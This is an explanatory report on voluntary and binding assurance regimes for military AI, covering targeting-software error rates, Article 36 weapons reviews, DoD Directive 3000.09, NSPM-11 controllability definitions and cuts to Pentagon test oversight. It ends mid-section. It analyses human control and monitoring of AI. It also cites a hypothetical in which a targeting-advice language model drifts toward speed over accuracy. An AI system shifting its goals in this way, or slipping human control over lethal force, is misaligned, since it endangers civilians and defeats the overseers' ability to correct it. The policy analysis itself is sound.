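# Voluntary and binding assurance regimes for military AI systems

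## What is an assurance regime, and what makes one binding?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage for targets, to plan operations and, in some weapons, to select and attack a target with no further human action. Commanders, legislatures, allies and civilians near the targets have reason to ask whether such systems are lawful and reliable, and whether humans control them. *Assurance* is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has its claimed properties. An *assurance regime* is the set of rules and bodies that determine who must show what about a system, to whom, and what happens if they cannot. Some regimes are voluntary, meaning that an army or supplier sets its own rules and may relax them, while others are legally binding.

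Military AI systems are already in heavy use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US forces used Maven, a targeting platform, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, a tenfold increase on what had been possible before it. In May, Stanley (2026), the AI chief of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War), told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in a press release titled *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, but it did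 not name any test, any pass mark or anyone outside the department who would see the results, which are the details an assurance regime is meant to specify.

### A system that marks vehicles

Suppose an army buys software that marks vehicles in drone video. A model trained on labelled images draws a box around each vehicle it classes as military, with a score beside the box. An operator approves or rejects each box, and approved vehicles go onto a list from which a commander orders strikes. The software cannot fire anything.

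The system is invented, but its parts are ordinary. According to CSIS, Maven's computer-vision models put a yellow box around potential targets in live video, human analysts validate the labels, and a user can then choose an aircraft or other strike asset and order the strike from the same screen.

### Claim, evidence, argument

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the justification for confidence in a system, such as the vehicle-marking system, into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what people have observed of the system. The argument is the reasoning for why observations made under one set of conditions support a claim about different conditions.

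In an example with made-up figures, the supplier claims that, on the roads where the army will use the system, at least 95 of every 100 vehicles it marks will be military. Its evidence is a trial with 900 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones. The system marks 855 of the military vehicles and 5 of the civilian ones, so more than 99 percent of its marks are right. The supplier's argument is that this result supports the claim because the trial range resembles those roads.

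Suppose the system is then used over a real road, where 100 of every 1,000 vehicles are military and 900 are civilian. The software performs exactly as it did in the trial, marking 95 percent of the military vehicles and 5 percent of the civilian ones. That gives 95 correct marks and 45 wrong ones, so about a third of the boxes on the operator's screen surround civilian vehicles. The trial was honest and the claim was clear, but the assurance failed because the argument left out the mix of traffic.

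This is the failure that worries Richard and colleagues most. A claim without evidence gives confidence with no basis, and evidence without a claim gives test data that inform no judgment, but both gaps are fairly easy to spot. A weak argument between a good claim and good data looks like assurance. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter practice, offers a useful check here: evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its negation. The supplier's 99 percent does not, since the trial would have produced the same score whether the claim about the road was true or false. Had the supplier reported the two error rates separately, anyone who knew the traffic could have redone the sum. (How many vehicles a trial needs is a further matter, for the statistics of testing.)

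Official definitions are similarly cautious. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), several of whose authors are from the Pentagon's AI office, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". That confidence does not extend to use outside the scope. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory, adds that assurance is not a guarantee, and that a team which has found no evidence against its own system probably hasn't looked hard enough.

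The Pentagon authors' framework deliberately prescribes no criteria for acceptable performance and risk, and tells developers to set them. Somebody therefore still has to choose 95 as the threshold, and somebody needs the authority to reject a system that scores 94. Richard and colleagues note that the decision to field a system usually rests with an authority outside the test organisation, which weighs the test results against operational need, cost and schedule. Unless a rule prevents it, that authority can field a system to meet a deadline despite good evidence against doing so.

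### The law on attack

Much of what an army ought to show comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which governs how parties may fight and whom they may attack. Three of its rules apply to every attack.

- **Distinction:** the parties must tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives.
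- **Proportionality:** nobody may launch an attack expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

None of the three names an error rate. The vehicle-marking system's record bears most directly on distinction. It says next to nothing about proportionality, because a box around a truck does not count the people in the house beside it. Precautions are harder still. Was a three-second look at the screen "everything feasible"? That depends on what else the operator could have checked, how fast the truck was moving and what the commander knew about the road, and two careful lawyers with the full recording in front of them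 might disagree. (A state's duty to check a new weapon before using it, the weapons review, is a separate obligation.)

### Binding and testable

The duty of precaution is legally binding, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether an army had complied with it. People debating military AI tend to conflate whether a rule is binding with whether compliance can be verified, as though a treaty would settle both.

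A *binding rule* is one whose breach has legal consequences that the party bound cannot waive by itself. A rule can be compulsory for staff without being binding in this sense. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), for example, is a directive that repeatedly uses the word "must", and staff have to comply with it. But the ministry can rewrite its own directive, and the cover note calls it an "aiming point" and advises teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. For the ministry as a whole, the requirements are therefore voluntary, except where they restate an existing legal duty.

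A rule is *testable* if someone other than the party it binds can determine from evidence whether that party complied. "The operator must believe the vehicle is military" is clear but not testable, because no outsider can inspect a belief. A log could show whether an operator followed the rule "The operator must view each box for ten seconds before approving it." A testable rule can still be a poor one, since an operator can stare at a box for ten seconds while thinking about something else.

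The two properties combine in four ways:

| | An outsider can test compliance | An outsider can hardly test compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Numerical limits in US–Soviet arms control treaties | The duty to take feasible precautions in attack |
| **Voluntary** | A technical standard that fixes how to measure a classifier's error rate | NATO's principles for responsible use of AI |

The scheme draws heavily on *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which describes international rules along three dimensions: obligation, precision, and delegation, which is the authority that third parties have to interpret and apply the rules. Each can vary independently. Precision is closely related to testability, but an outsider can't test compliance with even a precise rule if the evidence stays on a classified network.

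Almost no rules for military AI are both binding and testable. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) says that no binding standards govern how such systems are designed, validated or deployed. Many rules are voluntary and vague. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) lists NATO's principles, which include reliability and bias mitigation, among the non-binding tools. An ally could call the vehicle-marking system reliable and nobody could prove otherwise, because the principle, as listed there, sets no figure for reliability. National wording is also vague. The Cove, an Australian Army website, sets the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" beside the British "appropriate human oversight". Both depend on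 the word "appropriate", which each army can interpret for itself.

Rules can move from one cell to another. Persi Paoli and Afina point out that technical standards, though not law, become conditions that a developer must meet to win a military contract. Once a standard is a term of the contract, it can bind the supplier, but it still does not bind the army. Vague law can also become more precise. The competition rules in the European Community's founding treaty were mostly imprecise, and Abbott and colleagues describe how court judgments and later regulations turned them into a detailed body of law. That change depends on delegation to a court that receives cases and sees the evidence.

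There is a reasonable case for keeping assurance regimes voluntary. Abbott and colleagues decline to rank harder law above softer law, because states that dispute a norm or guard their sovereignty will often accept a loose arrangement when they would refuse a strict one. Persi Paoli and Afina add that current world politics makes new treaties difficult to negotiate. These points explain why a rule might not be binding, but they do little to justify leaving it vague. Governments seem to recognize this. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that a central conclusion of five regional consultations in 2025 was that work on responsible military AI must turn from principles to practical tools.

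### Three kinds of system

A rule's reach also depends on what it regulates. An *autonomous weapon system* can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Such weapons are older than the current debate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite Israel's Harpy, which has targeted radar emitters since the late 1980s. States discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus.

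A *decision-support system* proposes or ranks targets or actions, on which a human then decides. The vehicle-marking system belongs here.

*General-purpose models* are large language models that companies build without a specific military task in mind. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies on 1 May 2026 to put advanced AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Air Force Personnel Center noted in September that versions of ChatGPT and Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon service.

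A rule that a human must approve every attack would forbid an autonomous weapon from doing what makes it autonomous. The vehicle-marking system complies with the rule from its first day, even if the operator approves every box within a second. A general-purpose model may fall outside the rule altogether because it attacks nothing, though it may write the summary that persuades the commander. According to the Agent Network release, the product "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That description puts it outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon but leaves open how strongly its options influence the people who choose. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of this gap, in which advisory systems can shape lethal decisions and still fall outside strict definitions.

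A rule that requires realistic testing before use faces a different problem with each kind of military AI system. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that the worries about a narrow autonomous weapon are mostly about reliability, predictability and mistaken targets, which a trial of the weapon can address. Target-recommending software adds the human tendency to accept what a machine proposes, which a trial without operators would miss. The supplier of a general-purpose model may not know how it will be used. The supplier can test the model, but the commander relies on what Richard and colleagues call the deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, its operators and the organisation around them.

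Wood and colleagues conclude that rules should name specific systems and drop the word "AI". They are right that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another, but the kinds overlap. Their examples include Ukrainian modules that let a drone finish its attack alone after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Maven, a decision-support system, has included Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model. If an army fitted one of those modules to a drone sent after a marked vehicle, the drone would be an autonomous weapon for the last stretch of its flight. A rule based on how the drone is used might cover that change, but a rule based on the product's label would not.

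### Four points of comparison

Four questions are the most useful for comparing regimes for military AI, and the vehicle-marking system raises all of them. The first is what evidence the supplier and the army must show before the first strike, and who may refuse approval. The second is what records the software and the operator leave behind, and who may read them. The third is who is responsible after harm, such as when a marked and approved truck turns out to have been carrying a family. The fourth is whether anyone outside the army can verify a *control claim*, a statement that humans can understand, direct, limit and stop what the system does. When the army says that its operator is in control because the operator can press "reject", an outsider would want to know how often the operator does so and what the operator could see at the time.

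## How far does the existing law of war already require proof?

The law of war contains one general duty to check a weapon before use, the weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, applies to any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Of the rules already in force, this one comes closest to an assurance regime for military AI, so how far existing law requires proof depends largely on how much proof a weapons review requires.

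### How a review works

The duty to review new weapons falls on the state, which decides who carries out the review. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), compared the procedures that six states had made available. Four used a committee, and two assigned the review to a single official who consults experts. A state that buys a weapon has the same duty as one that builds it. Lawand stresses that the buyer cannot simply accept the manufacturer's or another state's view that the weapon is lawful.

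Reviews should start early and recur. The UK Ministry of Defence (2016) said it reviews equipment when it commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular product, and when the finished product enters service. Lawand would add another review whenever new evidence appears about how a weapon performs, even after purchase. Belgium's rules already provided for such reviews.

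According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), the reviewer first checks that Article 36 applies to the item, then looks for a rule that bans or restricts that particular kind of weapon. If there is none, the reviewer asks whether a general rule, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks, would forbid the weapon's normal or expected use. The words "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36 allow for conditional approval. In Buchan's hypothetical example, tests show that a driverless vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders those limits as a checklist.

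An Article 36 review could have protected the army that bought the vehicle-marking system. At the error rates in the system's trial, 95 of every 100 marks will be right only where military vehicles make up at least half the traffic. A careful reviewer could make that proportion a condition of use, which would greatly reduce the harm done by the supplier's flattering trial. But Article 36 does not require the reviewer to calculate it.

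### Who reviews, and who doesn't

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including China and Russia. In an ICRC (2016) article, Gilles Giacca wrote that between 15 and 20 states were known to run their own reviews. Giacca added that many others rely on manufacturers' information and other states' reviews, which is roughly what Lawand's guide warns buyers against. Buchan gives a figure of fewer than 20 but takes it from a 2019 article, so the number may have grown since. The figure also leaves out any state that reviews in secret. When the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute compiled national procedures, it could describe those of only nine states (SIPRI 2017): the United States, New Zealand and seven European countries.

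The United States is on that list although it never ratified the Protocol. Israel, India and Pakistan are not parties to it either. Buchan knows of only two non-parties that review weapons, the United States and Israel, and both do so as a matter of policy. The U.S. government has said expressly that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The U.S. Department of Defense told SIPRI in a questionnaire reply that the services review weapons under their own regulations, with no single formal mechanism. The policy can be strict. A Navy instruction that Lawand quotes forbids the service to acquire or field any weapon without a legal review, but the Pentagon can rewrite the policy.

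The law arguably binds these states anyway, because Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions obliges states to respect IHL and to ensure respect for it. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) argue in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that a state fails to take a reasonable step to prevent violations if it fields a military AI system without assessing whether it can be used lawfully. They read the duty as covering any AI capability, weapon or not, and continuing after fielding. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires a review before fielding but considers it narrower than Article 36, since it covers only IHL and doesn't extend to the research stage. Either reading is hard to enforce against a government that rejects it, because no court routinely hears such disputes.

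### What Article 36 leaves open

Article 36's biggest omission, for anyone who wants proof, is a standard of evidence. A state must "determine" whether a weapon is lawful, but the article doesn't specify a test method, an error rate or a level of confidence. This matters less with a rifle, because a reviewer can presume that the soldier holding it will obey the law. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that this presumption fails once the weapon itself distinguishes lawful from unlawful targets. The reviewer then has to decide what standard of compliance is acceptable in a machine. Buchan argues that technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions or refuse approval. He doesn't think a good test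 record is enough, because without a technical explanation the result may be "more luck than judgement". States can adopt this standard, but Article 36 doesn't require them to.

The state also decides how independent its review body is. Most of the bodies that Lawand examined sat under the defence ministry, which is usually the department that wants the weapon. Sweden was the exception, where the government appointed the body. Lawand asks for impartiality and argues that a finding of illegality should legally bar the purchase, but Article 36 specifies neither safeguard.

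Lawand explains that another article of the Protocol requires states to share their review procedures with the other parties but lets them keep their findings to themselves. In 2006, most American review reports were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests, even though the United States denied that the treaty bound it. Britain and France were parties but had not released even the instructions for their reviews. Britain has since described its process publicly, but Buchan reports that states still tend to conduct reviews in secret, which raises doubts about whether some do them properly or at all.

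Article 36 also sets no penalty for a late, cursory or missing review. The rule is binding, since a breach makes the state responsible under general international law, but another state would have to learn of the breach before it could invoke that responsibility. Buchan infers from the numbers that many parties probably don't comply.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the supplier of the vehicle-marking system retrains its model on new footage after the system has been reviewed. The new version marks 97 percent of military vehicles, up from 95, and 8 percent of civilian ones, up from 5. On the trial range, where most vehicles are military, the share of marks that are correct falls only from 99.4 to 99.1 percent. On a real road, where nine in ten vehicles are civilian, the operator now sees 97 correct marks and 72 wrong ones for every 1,000 vehicles. Wrong marks have risen from about a third of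 the total to more than two fifths.

Article 36 requires states to review only "new" weapons, so a state must decide whether a modified system counts as new. Buchan treats it as new if the change is material. Under this test, cyber-defence software that gains the ability to attack enemy networks needs a fresh review, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. The UK ministry's test is broader and covers any change in use or capability, while Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan's test is probably the best reading of the treaty's words, but it is hard to apply to software. Nobody can tell whether a retrained model has changed materially until somebody measures its error rates, and a state that reviews only after a material change may have no reason to measure them.

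The vehicle-marking software does not fire anything, so it comes under Article 36 only if it is a *means* of warfare. Buchan uses a common definition of the term as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability. Buchan therefore counts three systems that Israel has used in Gaza: Lavender, which marks suspected militants; Gospel, which marks buildings and other structures; and Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. Humans make the final decision in each case, but the software informs the targeting. The vehicle-marking software would clearly meet this definition, though mapping and navigation software would not.

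According to Buchan, the United States legally reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 Army regulation limits a weapon system to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, which software that marks targets on a screen does not have. The United States could therefore leave a targeting platform such as Maven out of its legal reviews without breaking its own policy.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review. They see the problem in how the army uses the output, above all in the speed and number of targets. A reviewer who considered expected use could ask how many names an analyst will check in a day and cap that number. That would be a good condition, and Article 36 allows it, but Article 36 equally allows a review that looks only at the software.

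An army buys a general-purpose large language model to summarise supply reports. Nobody reviews it, which is reasonable because that task is not a means of warfare. Months later, an intelligence officer pastes in drone reports and asks the model which trucks to strike first.

This case is fairly easy in law. Buchan holds that when a state finds a military use for software built for the police, it must review the software from that moment, and the same reasoning should cover a summariser that becomes a targeting aid. In practice this case is the hardest of the three, because reviews normally start when the people who develop, buy or modify equipment notify the reviewer, and here nobody has done any of those things. Assaad and Dorsey describe a real precedent in Project Maven, which began as a video-analysis tool and became a targeting tool partly because its operators experimented with it.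 Lawand suggests that reviewers should be able to start a review themselves, as they can in Norway and Sweden, but that helps only if they hear about the new use.

### Is existing law enough?

Those who say that IHL needs no supplement for AI have a good argument. IHL binds every party to an armed conflict, and no ministry or supplier can opt out of it. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI confirm that it applies to all means and methods of warfare, so new kinds of system are covered too. IHL also adapts as technology changes. What counts as a "feasible" precaution should expand as sensors, logs and tests improve, whereas an error rate that diplomats fixed today for image classifiers might mean little in five years. Article 36 exists so that the law can deal with weapons its drafters had never seen. Practice can also improve without a new treaty. *Progressing the Legal Review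 of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that Australia has convened three expert meetings since 2023 to strengthen national reviews.

This argument does show that law applies in all three hard cases. The degraded model is arguably new, and the language model became a means of warfare when the officer asked it about trucks. A state that denies that targeting software needs a review must still obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions each time it strikes a marked vehicle.

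The argument is much weaker on proof, because IHL does not ensure in any of the three cases that someone produces evidence when it would be useful, or that anyone outside the army sees it. The claim about adaptation is also weaker than it looks. Europe's competition rules had a court whose published judgments made them more precise. Weapons reviewers write confidential opinions for their own ministries, so two states can reach opposite conclusions about the same software and neither will find out. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, warned in 2016 that narrow readings and inconsistent outcomes could let unacceptable weapons into service.

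Goussac and Liivoja, who both work on weapons reviews, go further. They argue that a review applies whatever standards exist but cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses it should prohibit. Because each state reviews alone, they add, reviews don't bring states closer to a shared interpretation. They still call reviews essential, since a national body will have to apply any standard that states do agree on. They also think states could disclose how they review, when, and against which standards, without revealing any result. Such disclosure would be useful, but it would show only that a process exists.

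### Civil AI law steps aside

Civil regulation does not supply the missing evidence standard, because it excludes military use. The EU AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force, but the main checking duty in that law has no evidence standard. The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty on AI and human rights from the same year, also excludes matters of national defence.

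The word "exclusively" limits the EU exclusion. If the maker of the vehicle-marking system sells it only to armies, the act doesn't apply. If the maker also sells it to border police, it must meet the act's requirements for police use, but those requirements still don't cover an army's use of the system. A company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it trained and tested the model, regardless of who else buys it.

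Cheverton (2025), in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, calls such boundaries porous at best. Cheverton writes for the defence community, with sponsorship from the AI company PrimerAI, and is mainly concerned that rules for general-purpose systems could change what armed forces can buy even where military use is exempt. For assurance, this porosity is useful because an army could ask for test documents that the supplier has already had to write. But those documents would describe the model in civilian use and would not show how often it misranks trucks for an officer in a hurry.

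### Reviewing more than once

Many specialists would respond to the hard cases by repeating the review. Sanders and Copeland argued in 2020 that weapons capable of learning would need continuing legal review. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) gives the fullest version of this proposal. In one of its invented examples, drones pass thorough testing and then kill several civilians during a month-long operation, because a local clothing pattern, seen from a particular angle, triggers a misclassification. In another, a language model that advises on targets picks up the urgency in officers' messages and begins to favour speed over accuracy. Both faults were present at the review and neither system has changed since, so a rule that requires a new review only after a modification would not apply.

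Under Kwik's *iterative review*, approval is provisional and rests on what the reviewer could reasonably know at the time. The review continues after the army has fielded the system, and the army collects new data itself, without waiting for complaints. The reviewer can revise the legal finding quickly when those data arrive. Kwik suggests a ban on flying the drones where people commonly wear such patterns, and would consider withdrawing approval for the language model.

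Kwik concedes that a duty to keep reviewing weapons is hard to find in the text of Article 36, so for now continued review is a recommendation. It would also be expensive, especially for smaller states, and probably too slow to have helped in the hypothetical drone example, where the incidents all occur within a month. Kwik therefore also proposes monitoring in the field. Each platoon in the example might dismiss its own incident as a freak accident, and only a commander who saw all the reports together would notice the pattern. Armies have doctrine for this kind of learning but often don't follow it. Kwik cites research which found that American after-action data were frequently incomplete, and notes that most assessments cover whether the strike worked but seldom record harm to civilians.

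Buchan rejects continuous review and would keep material change as the trigger for a new review. That seems to be the right reading of the treaty, but it leaves the measurement problem unsolved. One solution would be to keep the legal trigger and define it numerically. The supplier would rerun a fixed set of tests on every new version and report both error rates to the reviewer, and a shift beyond an agreed margin would reopen the review. Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, makes a compatible proposal in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). Once a system changes beyond a certain threshold, the state must review it again, and the supply contract should oblige the manufacturer to cooperate and make the changes the review requires.

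With a trigger like that, an auditor with access to the test results could check whether the army had reviewed the system when it should have. For the vehicle-marking system, the jump from 5 to 8 percent would prompt a new review within days of the update. The trigger would not catch Kwik's clothing pattern, which no fixed test set contained. To find that fault, someone would have to investigate after the strikes to establish who was hit.

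## What do armed forces' own rules and national statutes require?

The United States does not accept that Article 36 binds it, so its main rule on autonomous weapons is one the Pentagon wrote for itself. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, fills several gaps in Article 36. It names the officials who must approve a weapon, lists what they must verify, and requires testing before and after fielding. It does not ban any type of weapon.

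### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive counts a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone that loses contact with its pilot and homes in on the truck the pilot had chosen is therefore semi-autonomous, although it finishes the attack alone. It would be autonomous if its designers meant it to attack any other truck of the same model.

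An autonomous weapon normally goes through a *senior review* twice. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer. Before fielding, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

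Several kinds of weapon are exempt. Here is how the rules would apply to the vehicle-marking software and to some other invented systems:

| System | Class under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-marking software that only puts boxes on a screen | Probably not a weapon system, so outside the directive | No |
| The same software in an armed drone, with an operator choosing each truck | Semi-autonomous | No |
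| An armed drone that searches a road and strikes whatever it classes as a military vehicle | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No, exempt as local defence |
| A roadside device that picks out vehicles and stalls their engines with radio waves | Autonomous | No, exempt as non-lethal and non-kinetic |

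The exemption for local defence is sensible, because a crew facing incoming missiles has seconds to respond. It covers only attacks on equipment, so a gun that selected human targets would need the review. Exempt weapons must still pass the tests and legal reviews that apply to other weapons. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told reporters that other policies already governed them, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

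The directive barely covers software that proposes targets to humans (the first row of the table), even though such software has probably shaped far more American strikes in 2026 than autonomous weapons have.

### Tests without pass marks

For the weapons its policy covers, the Department of Defense requires *verification*, which checks that hardware and software meet their specification, and *validation*, which checks that they suit their intended use. The weapons must then undergo realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for behaviour nobody anticipated. These requirements also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the department buys them.

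After the first operational trials, any change to the weapon must undergo further tests to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features, and the service that owns the weapon must monitor whether new conditions require more testing. This improves on Article 36 because, if the supplier retrained the model in the armed drone, the drone would need testing again whether or not a lawyer thought it had become a "new" weapon.

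However, the directive does not set a pass mark. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive requires the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and to work with the Pentagon's AI office on "concrete, testable requirements" for its ethical principles. Outsiders who have only the directive cannot test compliance, though insiders who have those thresholds and requirements may be able to.

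Its best-known phrase, which requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", has the same problem. It is a rule about design and does not require a human to approve each attack. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that trials have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow such judgement. The armed drone could pass if trained operators spent ten seconds on each truck during the trial, even though the same operators might spend one second in combat.

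A flexible phrase is defensible because a compulsory ten-second pause would make the ship's gun useless, while ten seconds might be far too short for a strike that staff have a day to plan. But the Pentagon could keep the flexibility and still require each programme to write down what level of judgement is appropriate for its weapon, and why, so that reviewers have something definite to test.

### The waiver, and what outsiders can learn

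The reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause sets no time limit and does not require anyone to publish the decision. It covers only the review, so the testing duties still apply.

People outside the department cannot easily tell how often it has used the review. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that any that did had received a waiver, which would be more worrying. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told civil society groups at a briefing that he could not comment on individual weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

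The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* binds every part of the department, and staff who ignore it can expect their superiors to discipline them. But allies, courts and the families of people killed cannot enforce it, and the department can replace it. The 2012 version was set to expire in November 2022 unless officials renewed it. The directive is therefore a voluntary regime for the department as a whole, though a fairly detailed one.

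### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and then review it every year. The Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. People still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

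The memorandum's own assurance section is broader than the directive. National security agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that it operates in accordance with law and policy. This requirement covers both the vehicle-marking software and the language model that ranks trucks.

The definitions are weaker than the words suggest. A system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An army that noticed a run of mistaken strikes and retrained its model the following week could claim to have done both. The definition does not clearly require the ability to stop a strike in time, which is much harder. Steerability means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. The memorandum never mentions human judgement over the use of force,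 and it orders an update to the directive without specifying whether that phrase should stay.

Some details may never be public. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard test methods to two White House officials, who review them before any publication. The president also ordered a classified annex.

Observers have read the memorandum in opposite ways. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) presents it as a more cautious turn by an administration that had earlier set out to dismantle regulatory barriers. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of giving constitutional rights only lip service. Each reading has some support in the text, which adds testing duties but also rescinds the previous administration's memorandum on the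 subject.

Agencies must end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the policy, but the memorandum sets no comparable penalty for an agency that fields an unreliable system. Under its last clause, it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges, independently of the armed services, whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The office oversees the test standards for autonomous weapons, approves test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether the weapons on its list have met those standards.

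In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. The figures come from Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which summarises an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Many of the 126 posts were empty. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* put the staff before the order at 82 civilians and 12 military members, so a cut to 30 civilians would still remove more than three in five. By September 2025 the office was back up to 45 positions.

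The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. This drop is weaker evidence than the staff's own accounts, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Staff told GAO that they each now handled more programmes, often outside their expertise, and pointed to particular gaps in electronic warfare. According to Defense News, the office also closed its directorate for emerging technologies, though it built up new units for cyber and space.

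GAO concluded that the cuts make weapons more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

Hegseth expected the cut to save $300 million a year, and later defended faster buying by arguing that it accepts more risk in acquisition to reduce risk in operations. This is a serious argument, since troops can also die because a weapon they need is still in trials. But weighing the two risks requires some estimate of how often untested weapons fail, and much of that evidence comes from the test office. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), senators complained that the department had still not provided any analysis to justify the decision.

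Under the directive, the Pentagon's AI office monitors AI in weapons and advises the secretary. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but an August 2025 memo placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). It therefore now reports to one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons for development.

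### What reaches a programme office

Rules about human oversight only help if the people who buy software come across them. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, checked this for the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software, using two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for conventional software. They broke each programme into the steps that a programme office would have to take while planning. For the documents and decisions required at each step, they assessed whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what AI needs.

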